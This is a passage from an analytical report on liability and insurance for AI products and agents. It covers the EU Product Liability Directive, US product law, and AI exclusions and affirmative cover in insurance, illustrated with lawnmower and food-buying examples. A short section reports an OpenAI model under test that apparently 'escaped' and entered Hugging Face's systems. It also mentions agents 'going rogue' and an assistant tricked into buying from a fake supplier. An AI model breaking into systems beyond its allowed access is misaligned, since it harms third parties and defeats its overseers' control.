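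Countries can also limit or exclude this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. An insurer covering the same mower in both countries therefore bears the risk of undiscoverable defects in Finland but mostly avoids it in Germany.

### Large modifications and the ten-year limit

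The law treats a substantially modified product as a new product. Under Article 4(18), where product-safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can qualify.

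The risk assessment therefore affects how updates are classified for years. If two companies ship the same updates, fewer will count as substantial modifications for the company that described its planned updates more broadly in that document. Courts seem unlikely to treat every update as foreseen because a company wrote "new abilities", but they will have to decide how specific the description must be.

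Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part they didn't change.

A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year deadline for suing, but ordinary updates do not. The deadline otherwise runs from the day the product reached the market, and extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Victims must also sue within three years of when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

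An ordinary update late in a product's life can therefore leave an injured person little or no time to sue. Suppose a mower reaches the market on 1 February 2027, and the company sends it a faulty but minor update in December 2036. Someone the mower injures in January 2037 has only days to start a case, and someone it injures in March has no claim under the Directive. If the update had been a substantial modification, either person could have sued until December 2046. To know how long it may face claims, an insurer has to record each update's date and whether the update was a substantial modification.

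### What victims cannot claim

The Directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover the defective product itself or property used only for professional purposes. If faulty software causes a fire in a bakery, the baker can claim for burns and a tenant upstairs can claim for furniture, but the bakery cannot claim for its ovens.

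The Directive also does not cover privacy violations, discrimination, or financial loss on its own, which rules out much of what businesses fear from AI, such as a wrong forecast or an agent that pays the wrong supplier. Businesses can still sue under contract or ordinary negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

For the damage it covers, the Directive removes some limits on liability. Claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Countries can't cap a manufacturer's total liability, so that liability can exceed the limit of any insurance policy. Under Article 15, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

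### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. Sweden's government proposed its law only on 15 October (Regeringskansliet, *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter*, 2026). In Austria, the justice ministry's draft had not yet become a government bill as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky.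 Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

If a country is late implementing a directive, a victim there generally can't sue a private company directly under it. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state. So for a while, the same faulty update could lead to strict liability in Munich and a dispute over the old law in Vienna.

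### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, made by judges. Many judges follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a guide that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Section 2 keeps the older rule that a product's defectiveness is judged as of "the time of sale or distribution". A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Hyperdimensional describes this design test as closer to negligence than to strict liability.

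Section 10 adds a duty to warn after sale. It applies when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the effort of a warning, and can identify customers who are probably unaware of the risk and reach them with a warning they can act on. The lawnmower company easily meets these conditions because it can send a message to every mower's owner, but a developer may not meet them if people downloaded its model anonymously.

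The duty to warn in section 10 doesn't require a seller to repair the product. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller volunteered to recall it and did so carelessly. Some states don't accept even section 10. If a hacker injures someone through an unpatched mower, an American victim would therefore have a weaker case than a European one. The child hurt by the faulty June update has better arguments, because the family can claim that the company wrote the update negligently, or that sending it out was a new distribution.

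American courts also disagree on whether software is a product at all. The Restatement's definition starts with tangible goods and extends to other things when people distribute and use them in a similar way. Hyperdimensional describes an informal "liability wall" around software, which sellers offer as is, under contracts that disclaim responsibility. The essay's main example of this protection weakening is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling. The essay overstates the ruling, in which a federal appeals court allowed a negligent-design claim to go ahead after a fatal car crash but did not decide that Snap was liable.

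Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She also let claims proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case.

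Europe may face the same difficulty, because the Directive covers software but excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would fall somewhere between information and a product. A claimant would do better to challenge how the company trained and tested it than to challenge the advice itself.

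*Raine v. OpenAI* bears more directly on changes after sale. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. In October they added the claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules on how the model should handle conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that their son misused the product and broke its terms of use. If a court accepted the parents' theory, a change in a model's instructions could create a design defect even if the model's underlying abilities stayed the same. An insurer that monitors only new model releases would miss such a change.

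Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in the US Senate in September 2025 but not enacted, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Companies that deploy AI would take on a developer's liability if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, which resembles the European approach.

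### When the owner doesn't install the update

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the motor insurer to pay first when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Section 4 lets the insurer exclude or limit cover for an insured person's own injuries if the accident results directly from software changes that the policy prohibits and that the insured person made or knew about. The insurer can do the same if the accident results directly from a failure to install updates that the insured person knew, or should have known, were safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if using the car without it would be unsafe.

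A pedestrian hit by the car still receives compensation, and the insurer may recover that money from the insured person at fault, as far as the policy allows. This protects strangers while giving owners a reason to install updates, and it seems a sensible model for other products with a clear owner. It is less useful when updates install themselves, or when an owner delays because the last update caused problems. It also doesn't help when the update itself is faulty. An owner who installed it promptly is not at fault, so the insurer has to pay and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

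### How contracts move the loss

A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape an injured consumer's claim under the Directive, but businesses are largely free to divide losses among themselves. AI vendors usually have the stronger bargaining position, and a typical contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

Suppose a property manager pays $5,000 a month for an AI agent that runs the heating in its buildings, under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. After the vendor changes the model, the agent turns the heating off during a frost, and burst pipes cause $1.5 million of damage. The vendor owes the property manager at most $60,000, or 4% of the loss. The property manager bears the other $1.44 million, unless its own insurance covers the damage and doesn't exclude AI. If its insurer pays and then pursues the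 vendor in its place, the same cap applies. Tenants never signed the contract, so in the EU those whose furniture was ruined could sue the vendor for their full losses if the agent was defective.

A cap based on fees also depends on the price of the product rather than on what it can do, so if the vendor halves its price, the cap halves too. If a new model can control the boilers as well as the thermostats and the monthly fee stays the same, the possible loss rises but the cap doesn't.

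Vendors accept more risk for copyright claims. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants, and pay any damages, if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the assistants' output. Google and OpenAI made similar promises the same year. Microsoft's promise requires customers to use the product's built-in filters, so a customer who disables them may lose the protection. These indemnities do not compensate people whom the product injures or misleads.

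The deployer, the business that uses the AI in its own service, therefore bears most other losses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The sum was small, but a deployer's AI can repeat the same mistake with thousands of customers before anyone complains.

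Hyperdimensional goes further, proposing that AI systems negotiate a contract for each business use. The developer would share more of the risk with a florist than with a hospital, and would be shielded from lawsuits in return. This could work well between a developer and its customers, but less well for bystanders, who never agreed to the contract. The contracts would include compensation for bystanders, but on terms that two other parties had negotiated.

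Under Article 12(2) of the Directive, a manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small supplier whose software caused the defect. The manufacturer's insurer should ask about such agreements, because they also prevent the insurer from recovering from that supplier.

### Four changes to one lawnmower

The June update to the lawnmower is the simplest case. In Europe the company is liable if the late-stopping blades make the mower defective, and they almost certainly do. If a supplier wrote the update and the company approved it, each may be liable for the whole amount, and the family can choose whom to sue.

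Suppose a landscaping firm retrains the mower's vision system on footage of golf courses, so that it cuts large lawns faster, and rents the mowers to homeowners. The retrained mower no longer recognises a crawling baby. If the original manufacturer had not foreseen this use, the modification is probably substantial, which makes the landscaping firm the mower's manufacturer. The firm's insurer may have set its premium as if it were only a gardening business.

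The firm's best argument is that the manufacturer consented, which would be convincing if the retraining used a tool the manufacturer sold for that purpose. The firm could also argue that the manufacturer kept control because it could still send updates. If that ability were enough, hardly anyone could modify a connected product outside the manufacturer's control, and Article 8(2) would have little effect on such products. Courts will probably ask who controlled the particular change. A homeowner who retrains a mower for private use doesn't become a manufacturer, because the rule applies to commercial activity.

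A start-up might instead build its own mower around a vision model that it downloaded for free. The start-up is liable to victims for the whole product, including defects in the model. The Directive does not cover the model's developer if the developer supplied the model as free and open-source software, outside any commercial activity. It isn't clear that this exception covers a large company that releases a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity, and some licences for downloadable models restrict use in ways that open-source licences do not.

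Even a commercial developer of an open model has a good defence against claims over later changes. It can't update copies that other people run, so its control probably ends at the download. Tran takes a similar view of a medical chatbot that a company builds on another firm's open model, finding the company's liability relatively clear and the developer's unsettled. An insurer covering a company that builds on an open model should assume that it will pay the whole claim.

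Finally, suppose an owner discovers in an afternoon that a certain sequence of voice commands makes the mower leave the garden and travel along the pavement, where it injures a neighbour. Nobody at the company knew it could do this. If the mower was defective, the owner's role doesn't reduce the company's liability to the neighbour. The company will struggle with the development risk defence, because it is hard to argue that an ability an ordinary owner found so quickly was undiscoverable. Its better argument is that the mower wasn't defective because nobody could reasonably foresee such use. That argument weakens once the owner posts a video, since the company can then expect others to copy the commands and can send a fix.

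An American court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design, such as a hard limit on where the mower can go, was available at the time of sale. It might also ask whether the company should have warned owners after the video appeared.

### Does strict liability make people pay twice?

Because it can be so hard to prove why an AI system caused harm, many legal scholars would go beyond these rules and adopt strict enterprise liability, under which a company pays for the injuries its AI causes even if nobody proves a defect. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, objects in the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (republished by Robinette) that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If companies must also insure the same injuries, customers pay for that second layer of cover through higher prices, and they end up worse off unless the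 gain in safety exceeds the added cost.

An example shows how large the gain would have to be. Suppose an AI product causes $10 million of medical bills a year, health insurers pay them all, and nobody can prove negligence. Under strict enterprise liability, the makers must insure the same $10 million. If their insurers pay out 65% of premiums in claims, the makers pay $15.4 million in premiums, which they add to their prices. Customers get $10 million of this back, either as damages or as lower health premiums when health insurers recover their costs from the makers. The other $5.4 million covers the liability insurers' overhead and profit.

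If strict liability prevents a share *r* of the injuries, it saves $10 million × *r* in medical bills, and the overhead falls to $5.4 million × (1 − *r*). The savings equal the overhead when *r* is 35%, which is one minus the loss ratio. By this calculation, strict liability is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about a third of the injuries.

That is a lot to ask of a ladder maker. It is more plausible for a company that can repair every unit overnight. In the lawnmower example, the faulty update caused all the additional injuries, and only the company could have prevented or reversed it. A health insurer can't charge the lawnmower company more for careless updates, and if it pays all the bills, the company has less reason to test them. Many victims also have losses that health insurance doesn't cover, such as lost income and damaged property, and for these liability insurance isn't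 a duplicate. (All of this assumes that the company can afford to pay.)

Geistfeld's objection is strongest where the maker can do little to prevent the harm, for instance when a customer retrains a downloaded model and puts it to a new use. In such cases, strict enterprise liability would mostly add a second premium. The objection is weaker against the Directive, which requires a defect, and weakest against liability for a bad update, where the maker caused the change and can undo it.

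## Silent, excluded and affirmative cover

When a court orders a firm to pay damages, the firm's insurer pays only if the policy covers that kind of loss. Insurers and lawyers distinguish three cases. Cover is affirmative when the policy names the risk and the insurer has charged for it. An exclusion removes the risk from the policy. Cover is silent when the policy neither names nor excludes the risk, so the insurer may have to pay for a loss it probably never priced. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds silent AI cover in professional, public liability, cyber, and directors' and officers' policies.

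### One wrong purchase under three wordings

An imaginary firm buys food for 300 school kitchens. It uses an AI assistant to draft orders, and an employee checks each one before sending it. The firm renews its insurance on 1 January 2026. In June the assistant's vendor releases an update that lets the assistant place orders by itself, and the firm switches this feature on. In September the assistant confuses two product codes and buys flour mixed with ground almonds. The schools cancel meals, buy emergency supplies and claim $600,000 from the firm.

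This is a financial loss, so it falls under the firm's errors-and-omissions policy, which has a $5 million limit and a $50,000 deductible. The policy covers mistakes in the firm's purchasing services and doesn't mention AI. The insurer could argue that software, not an employee, made the mistake. But the firm had authorised the assistant to buy on its behalf, so the insurer would probably have to pay $550,000. The insurer Chubb warns risk managers that organisations may be responsible for an AI system's harmful output because they authorised and relied on it, even if the vendor was partly at fault.

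If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal and the assistant makes the same mistake in 2027, the insurer pays nothing. If the firm instead buys an endorsement that covers AI errors up to a sub-limit of $250,000 (a lower limit within the policy), the insurer pays $250,000.

The June update raised the risk, but the policy's wording stayed the same. In January, before the update, an employee would probably have noticed the almonds. Under silent cover, the insurer bears the extra risk from June without charging for it, while under an exclusion the firm bears that risk.

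An update can take a product outside affirmative cover written specifically for it. Suppose an endorsement covers losses that people suffer by relying on false information from an AI system. That suits an assistant that drafts flour orders for an employee to read. If an update lets the assistant buy the flour itself, nobody has relied on anything it wrote, and the insurer could refuse to pay.

The same purchase could involve other policies. If a pupil with a nut allergy ends up in hospital, the family's injury claim falls under general liability. If a fraudster tricked the assistant into buying from a fake supplier, the firm might claim under a crime or cyber policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the legal claim rather than the technology, so the wording of a complaint can determine which policy applies. It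 also warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately. The exclusions can overlap, and a firm with five policies may find that none covers its loss.

### NotPetya and silent cyber

Insurers have faced this problem before with cyberattacks. On 27 June 2017, attackers used an update to Ukrainian accounting software to release NotPetya, a program that wrecked computers while disguised as ransomware. It spread far beyond Ukraine and infected more than 40,000 machines at the American drug company Merck, about 10,000 of them within 90 seconds. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military.

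Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance, which covered every risk that the policies didn't exclude. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Merck sued in New Jersey, where a judge ruled in December 2021 that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. He noted that the insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks and had not changed their wording. An appeals court upheld the result in May 2023. The remaining insurers, with about $700 million at stake, settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

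Merck's case is the usual example of silent cyber, although its policies did cover damage to data and software. The policies did not make clear whether a state's attack on civilian computers counted as war. Courts generally read an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, and this judge was less sympathetic to the insurers because they had had years to fix the wording.

Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, opened a consultation on silent cyber in November 2016, months before the NotPetya attack, although Leung and colleagues date the concept to the attack's aftermath. In July 2017, about a week after the attack, the regulator told insurers to identify and manage the cyber risk in policies that didn't mention it. In January 2019 it asked their chief executives for plans to reduce unintended cover. That July, Lloyd's, the London insurance market,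 required its insurers to either exclude cyber losses or cover them explicitly. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020, and Lloyd's extended it to liability insurance and reinsurance in stages by July 2021.

Many property insurers then excluded cyber losses, so companies bought separate cyber policies, which took on the risk of another NotPetya. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude the worst state-backed attacks from cyber policies starting on or after 31 March 2023. The clauses must at least exclude attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself, and set out how to decide which state was responsible. Some of the industry's model clauses still cover computers outside the affected country, so a company in Merck's position might be able to claim under one of them, because most of Merck's damaged machines were not in Ukraine.

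The new war clauses came nearly six years after NotPetya. A company that renewed its policies each year could have had silent cover for a state's cyberattack in 2018, a property policy that excluded such attacks by 2020, and a cyber policy that excluded the largest ones by 2023.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI. Leung and colleagues think silent AI cover raises a harder question than silent cyber does. Silent cyber disputes are usually about whether a cyberattack caused some other loss, such as a factory fire. AI could be the cause of the loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

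### What the new exclusions remove

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, gives Verisk's description of them:

| Form | Policy it modifies | Harm it excludes |
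|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. If the food-buying firm's insurer added CG 40 47, the firm would lose cover for the pupil's allergic reaction. The form would not affect the schools' $600,000 claim, because general liability insurance doesn't cover purely financial losses anyway.

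All three forms define generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition depends on what the system can do, so an update can bring a product within it. For example, a machine-learning thermostat might fall outside the definition until its maker adds a chat feature.

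The word "responses" may also include the output of systems that few people would call generative. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective items before anyone noticed. The camera only sorts items into good and bad, but an insurer could argue that each verdict is a response.

American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link. Suppose a programmer at the oven-controller firm used an AI assistant to write part of the faulty update that burned down a bakery. The controller contains no AI, but the insurer could argue that the fire arose out of code written by AI. The link would be much weaker if AI had only summarised the meeting at which the firm approved the update.

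Policyholders can respond that courts also read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, as law firm Jones Day's guide *“A-Eye” on Coverage* points out. The guide advises firms to negotiate the phrase out of the policy, or at least keep cover for incidental uses of AI. In the oven case, the two principles favour opposite sides. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Claims Journal, in an article republished by Carrier Management, that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret these exclusions. Neither side can therefore safely count on winning.

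The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies cover people who manage employee benefit plans). It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. Its definition of AI, which Jones Day reproduces, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a spam filter would qualify.

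According to Carrier Management, the exclusion also applies when the policyholder fails to recognise AI content made by someone else. Suppose a finance director sends $20 million to criminals after a video call with a deepfake of the chief executive, and shareholders sue the board for weak controls. The insurer could refuse to defend the directors, even if the company has no AI of its own.

CSIS notes that when an exclusion contains the words "actual or alleged", a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved to trigger it. A claimant who adds a sentence about AI to a complaint could therefore leave the defendant uninsured. A well-advised claimant would leave that sentence out, since an uninsured defendant may be unable to pay.

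ISO's definition also does not distinguish between a system that writes text and one that acts. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, consider this workable for an exclusion but suggest that affirmative cover may need to treat agents separately. Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions with little or no human oversight, as the food-buying assistant did after June. An insurer willing to cover the assistant's drafts might charge more, or require a spending limit, to cover its purchases.

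### Filing an exclusion and using it

In April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. CSIS treats this as a milestone and says more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. But an insurer with an approved exclusion still has to add it to customers' policies, and the approval rate doesn't show how often that happens. AIG has secured the option to exclude AI losses later but said it had no current plans to do so.

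Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells cover to firms that lose theirs.

The approval rate also leaves out part of the market. Surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, generally don't need state approval for their wording, and Independent Agent reports that some of them had AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect. Other insurers may narrow cover without anything labelled an AI exclusion. Fenwick describes changes to definitions, application questions and the basic grant of cover, which a customer might notice only after making a claim.

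Later reports differ on how far the market has moved. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found in September that most insurers had still taken no position. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. Both could be right if exclusions are still uncommon but spreading quickly. Professional liability may have moved further. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) cites research by the broker Willis that insurers in that market moved from silence to explicit cover or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026.

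Insurers have a commercial reason to delay excluding AI. McMullin points out that a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some competitors may prefer to charge for the risk. A customer who dislikes an exclusion can move to an insurer whose policy still doesn't mention AI. The heaviest users of AI have the most to gain from moving, so insurers with silent policies are exposed to adverse selection.

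Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't exclude one troublesome risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions correct a pricing mistake, but object that insurers stop learning about AI when they exclude it. They want regulators to set a date for ending silent AI cover, much as Lloyd's did for cyber. American states have so far mostly ruled on the exclusions that insurers chose to submit. With a deadline, customers would at least know whether they were covered for AI, although an insurer with little data would probably meet it by excluding AI.

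### How much cover is still silent

Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The figure comes from a fact sheet by Aon, a broker that earns money by arranging insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes reports the criticism that AIUC benefits commercially from demand for specialist AI cover. Trout's co-authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Stanford University, the research organisation RAND, the insurers QBE and Generali, and Aon, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

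This share seems very hard to measure precisely. The same report quotes the view that many insurers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks" because they don't ask. But the general picture is plausible, since policies that name AI are few and new. Claims data won't settle the matter soon, either. According to Allianz Commercial, confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden among cyber, directors' and officers', and liability claims (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

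The May 2026 study by Leung and colleagues appears at first to contradict the 90% estimate. It covers 1,430 combinations, pairing each of 55 threats with each of 26 products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each combination as affirmative, silent, excluded, or without a public position. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code if doubts remained. They found a public position for 461 combinations, of which 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded.

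These percentages are shares of the 26 products studied, not of the risk insurers carry. The researchers selected 14 of the products, all AI policies or endorsements, because they offered affirmative cover. A start-up's new AI policy also counts as much as the whole market for standard cyber insurance. Most positions in the study could therefore be affirmative even if nearly all the money at risk were in silent policies.

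The coding also relied on insurers' public statements. If a product page named a threat, such as false output, the researchers coded it as affirmative without seeing the contract, so they call their result an upper bound. They were more cautious with exclusions. They counted Berkley's exclusion as removing 39 of the 55 threats and ISO's forms as removing only three, while acknowledging that a broad reading of "arising out of" in ISO's forms would remove many more.

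The study is more useful for showing which threats insurers want to cover. It sorts them into four tiers:

- Insurers openly cover false output, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive data and model drift.
- Cover is mostly silent for employees' unapproved use of AI, and for attacks that run up a customer's computing bill.
- Some insurers exclude threats that others are willing to cover, so the exclusion reflects a choice about which business to take on.
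- Ordinary private insurance does not handle some cases well, such as companies that lie about their use of AI, or a failure at a model supplier that many customers share.

The lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outside communication is also in the last tier. The researchers suggest that customers remove one of the three before looking for insurance.

The other mapping, a table the Geneva Association adapted from earlier work by Aon, looks bleaker. It compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. By CSIS's count, cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90, or about 80%. CSIS calls the table a picture of insurers' retreat from AI.

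That reading is too pessimistic, because a business needs only one suitable policy for each risk. Employment insurance, for example, is not meant to cover a patent dispute, whether or not AI is involved. If exactly one policy fully covered each of the 14 risks, 98 of the 112 combinations of risk and policy, or 87.5%, would still show no cover. The table was also published in October 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect, and does not show how cover is changing over time.

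In the individual entries, cover for injury and property damage from AI defects was still available under general and product liability insurance, for privacy breaches under cyber insurance, and for biased hiring under employment practices insurance. ISO's new forms affect the cover for injury and property damage, which was some of the clearest. CSIS adds that some AI risks had no cover anywhere, and that a loss of financial assets requires a crime policy, which most businesses don't have.

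### Policies that name AI

Insurers and specialist agencies have begun to sell affirmative cover, either as an endorsement to an existing policy or as a separate policy. Established insurers bear most of the risk on the policies that the agencies design and sell.

| Provider | Date | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL | October 2024 | Generative AI endorsement to a cyber policy |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Liability for AI model errors and agent failures, up to $25 million since January 2026 |
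| AIUC | July 2025 | Liability for AI agents, including false output and data leaks, up to $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Liability of businesses that use other companies' generative AI |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability for small and medium-sized businesses |
| CFC | June 2026 | Explicit AI wording in seven existing product lines |

Munich Re's older performance cover instead backs a promise that an AI vendor makes to its customers. Some other products are narrow. For example, the insurer Coalition announced an endorsement in December 2025 that pays for the response to a deepfake, but the customer would have to claim for money sent to the fraudster under its crime policy.

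A $25 million limit would be ample for the food-buying firm, but not for a bank whose agent trades or a hospital group whose agent schedules treatment. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times current limits, and they describe the policies as expensive and often narrow.

Whether a firm can buy a policy at all may matter more than the policy's limit. Testudo planned to cover injury, property damage, financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement and accidental disclosure of data. That would include most of what went wrong with the flour. But Independent Agent reports that Testudo would not yet insure AI developers, or vendors that customise a general model to create a specific system. The landscaping firm that retrained a lawnmower's vision system and rented out the mowers might therefore have trouble buying such a policy just when European law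 began to treat it as a manufacturer.

The policy's exclusions can also remove much of its cover. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including false output and outages, because one failure could affect thousands of customers at once. If the food-buying firm had such a policy, its claim would depend on why the assistant confused the product codes. The insurer would blame the model, and the firm would have to prove that its own faulty product list was the cause in order to get paid. Trout and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell the cause without good technical logs.

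The threats insurers advertise cover for aren't always the ones that cause reported harm. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared their 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift cover may still be useful, since a model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because customers can measure it.

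### When an AI model breaks into another company

In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led Garlick (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*, to ask whether cyber insurance was ready. Neither company's insurance policies are public, but standard wordings give some idea of who would pay in a case like this.

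The victim would first claim on its own cyber policy, which would normally pay for investigation and repairs after unauthorised access. Many policies don't require the victim to identify a human attacker. But if the wording requires a malicious act by a person, the insurer could argue that nobody intended the break-in. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that AI agents are raising new questions for insurers that have spent years defining a hack.

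After paying, the victim's insurer could try to recover the money from the developer, whose own cover is less certain. Errors-and-omissions insurance usually covers failures in what a company supplies to its customers, and a model under test hasn't been supplied to anyone. Product liability insurance has the same problem. General liability policies usually don't treat data as property, so they may not cover damage to it. The developer's best hope is probably cyber insurance, since many cyber policies cover claims that the policyholder's systems attacked someone else's. Insurers wrote that cover with hijacked computers in mind, and they may not have priced it for a developer that deliberately tests how well its models can hack.

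Shareholders might also sue the developer's executives. 新浪网's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, describes growing concern among insurers that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic could be held responsible for what their models do. Directors' and officers' insurance would normally pay for their defence. If the policy had an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, the executives would have to pay for it themselves unless the company did.

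## What an insurer can find out about a changing product

An insurer that covers AI by name has to decide how much to charge each customer. If it can't tell careful customers from careless ones, adverse selection may leave it insuring only the careless.

Suppose 100 firms use AI agents to answer customers and issue refunds. Forty test every update before switching it on, and each has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Another forty test some updates, and each has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The last twenty test nothing, and each has an expected loss of $60,000 a year. Each firm knows how much it tests, but the insurer doesn't. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the insurer has no expenses and that each firm will pay up to one and a half times its expected loss for full coverage.

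The average expected loss is $24,000, so the insurer charges everyone that amount. The careful firms won't pay more than $15,000, so they leave. The sixty firms that remain have an average expected loss of about $33,300, and the insurer raises its price to match. The half-careful firms would have stayed at $24,000, but they won't pay more than $30,000, so they leave too. The insurer is left with only the twenty riskiest firms, which have an expected loss of $60,000 each.

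If a careful firm will pay up to $15,000 a year for cover that costs $10,000 to provide, up to $5,000 is available for proving that it is careful. With one $1,000 inspection that stays valid for a year, the firm pays $11,000 and keeps its cover. If updates make each inspection out of date after three months, the firm needs four a year, and it will still pay the resulting price of $14,000. With monthly updates and monthly inspections, the price is $22,000 and the firm leaves. Frequent updates can therefore drive careful customers away even when the insurer can reliably identify them.

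### What the customer doesn't know either

A firm knows whether its staff check an AI agent's refunds, but it may know little about what the underlying model can do. The developer may not know either. OpenAI's staff discovered only in July 2026 that two existing settings nearly tripled a model's score on puzzle games.

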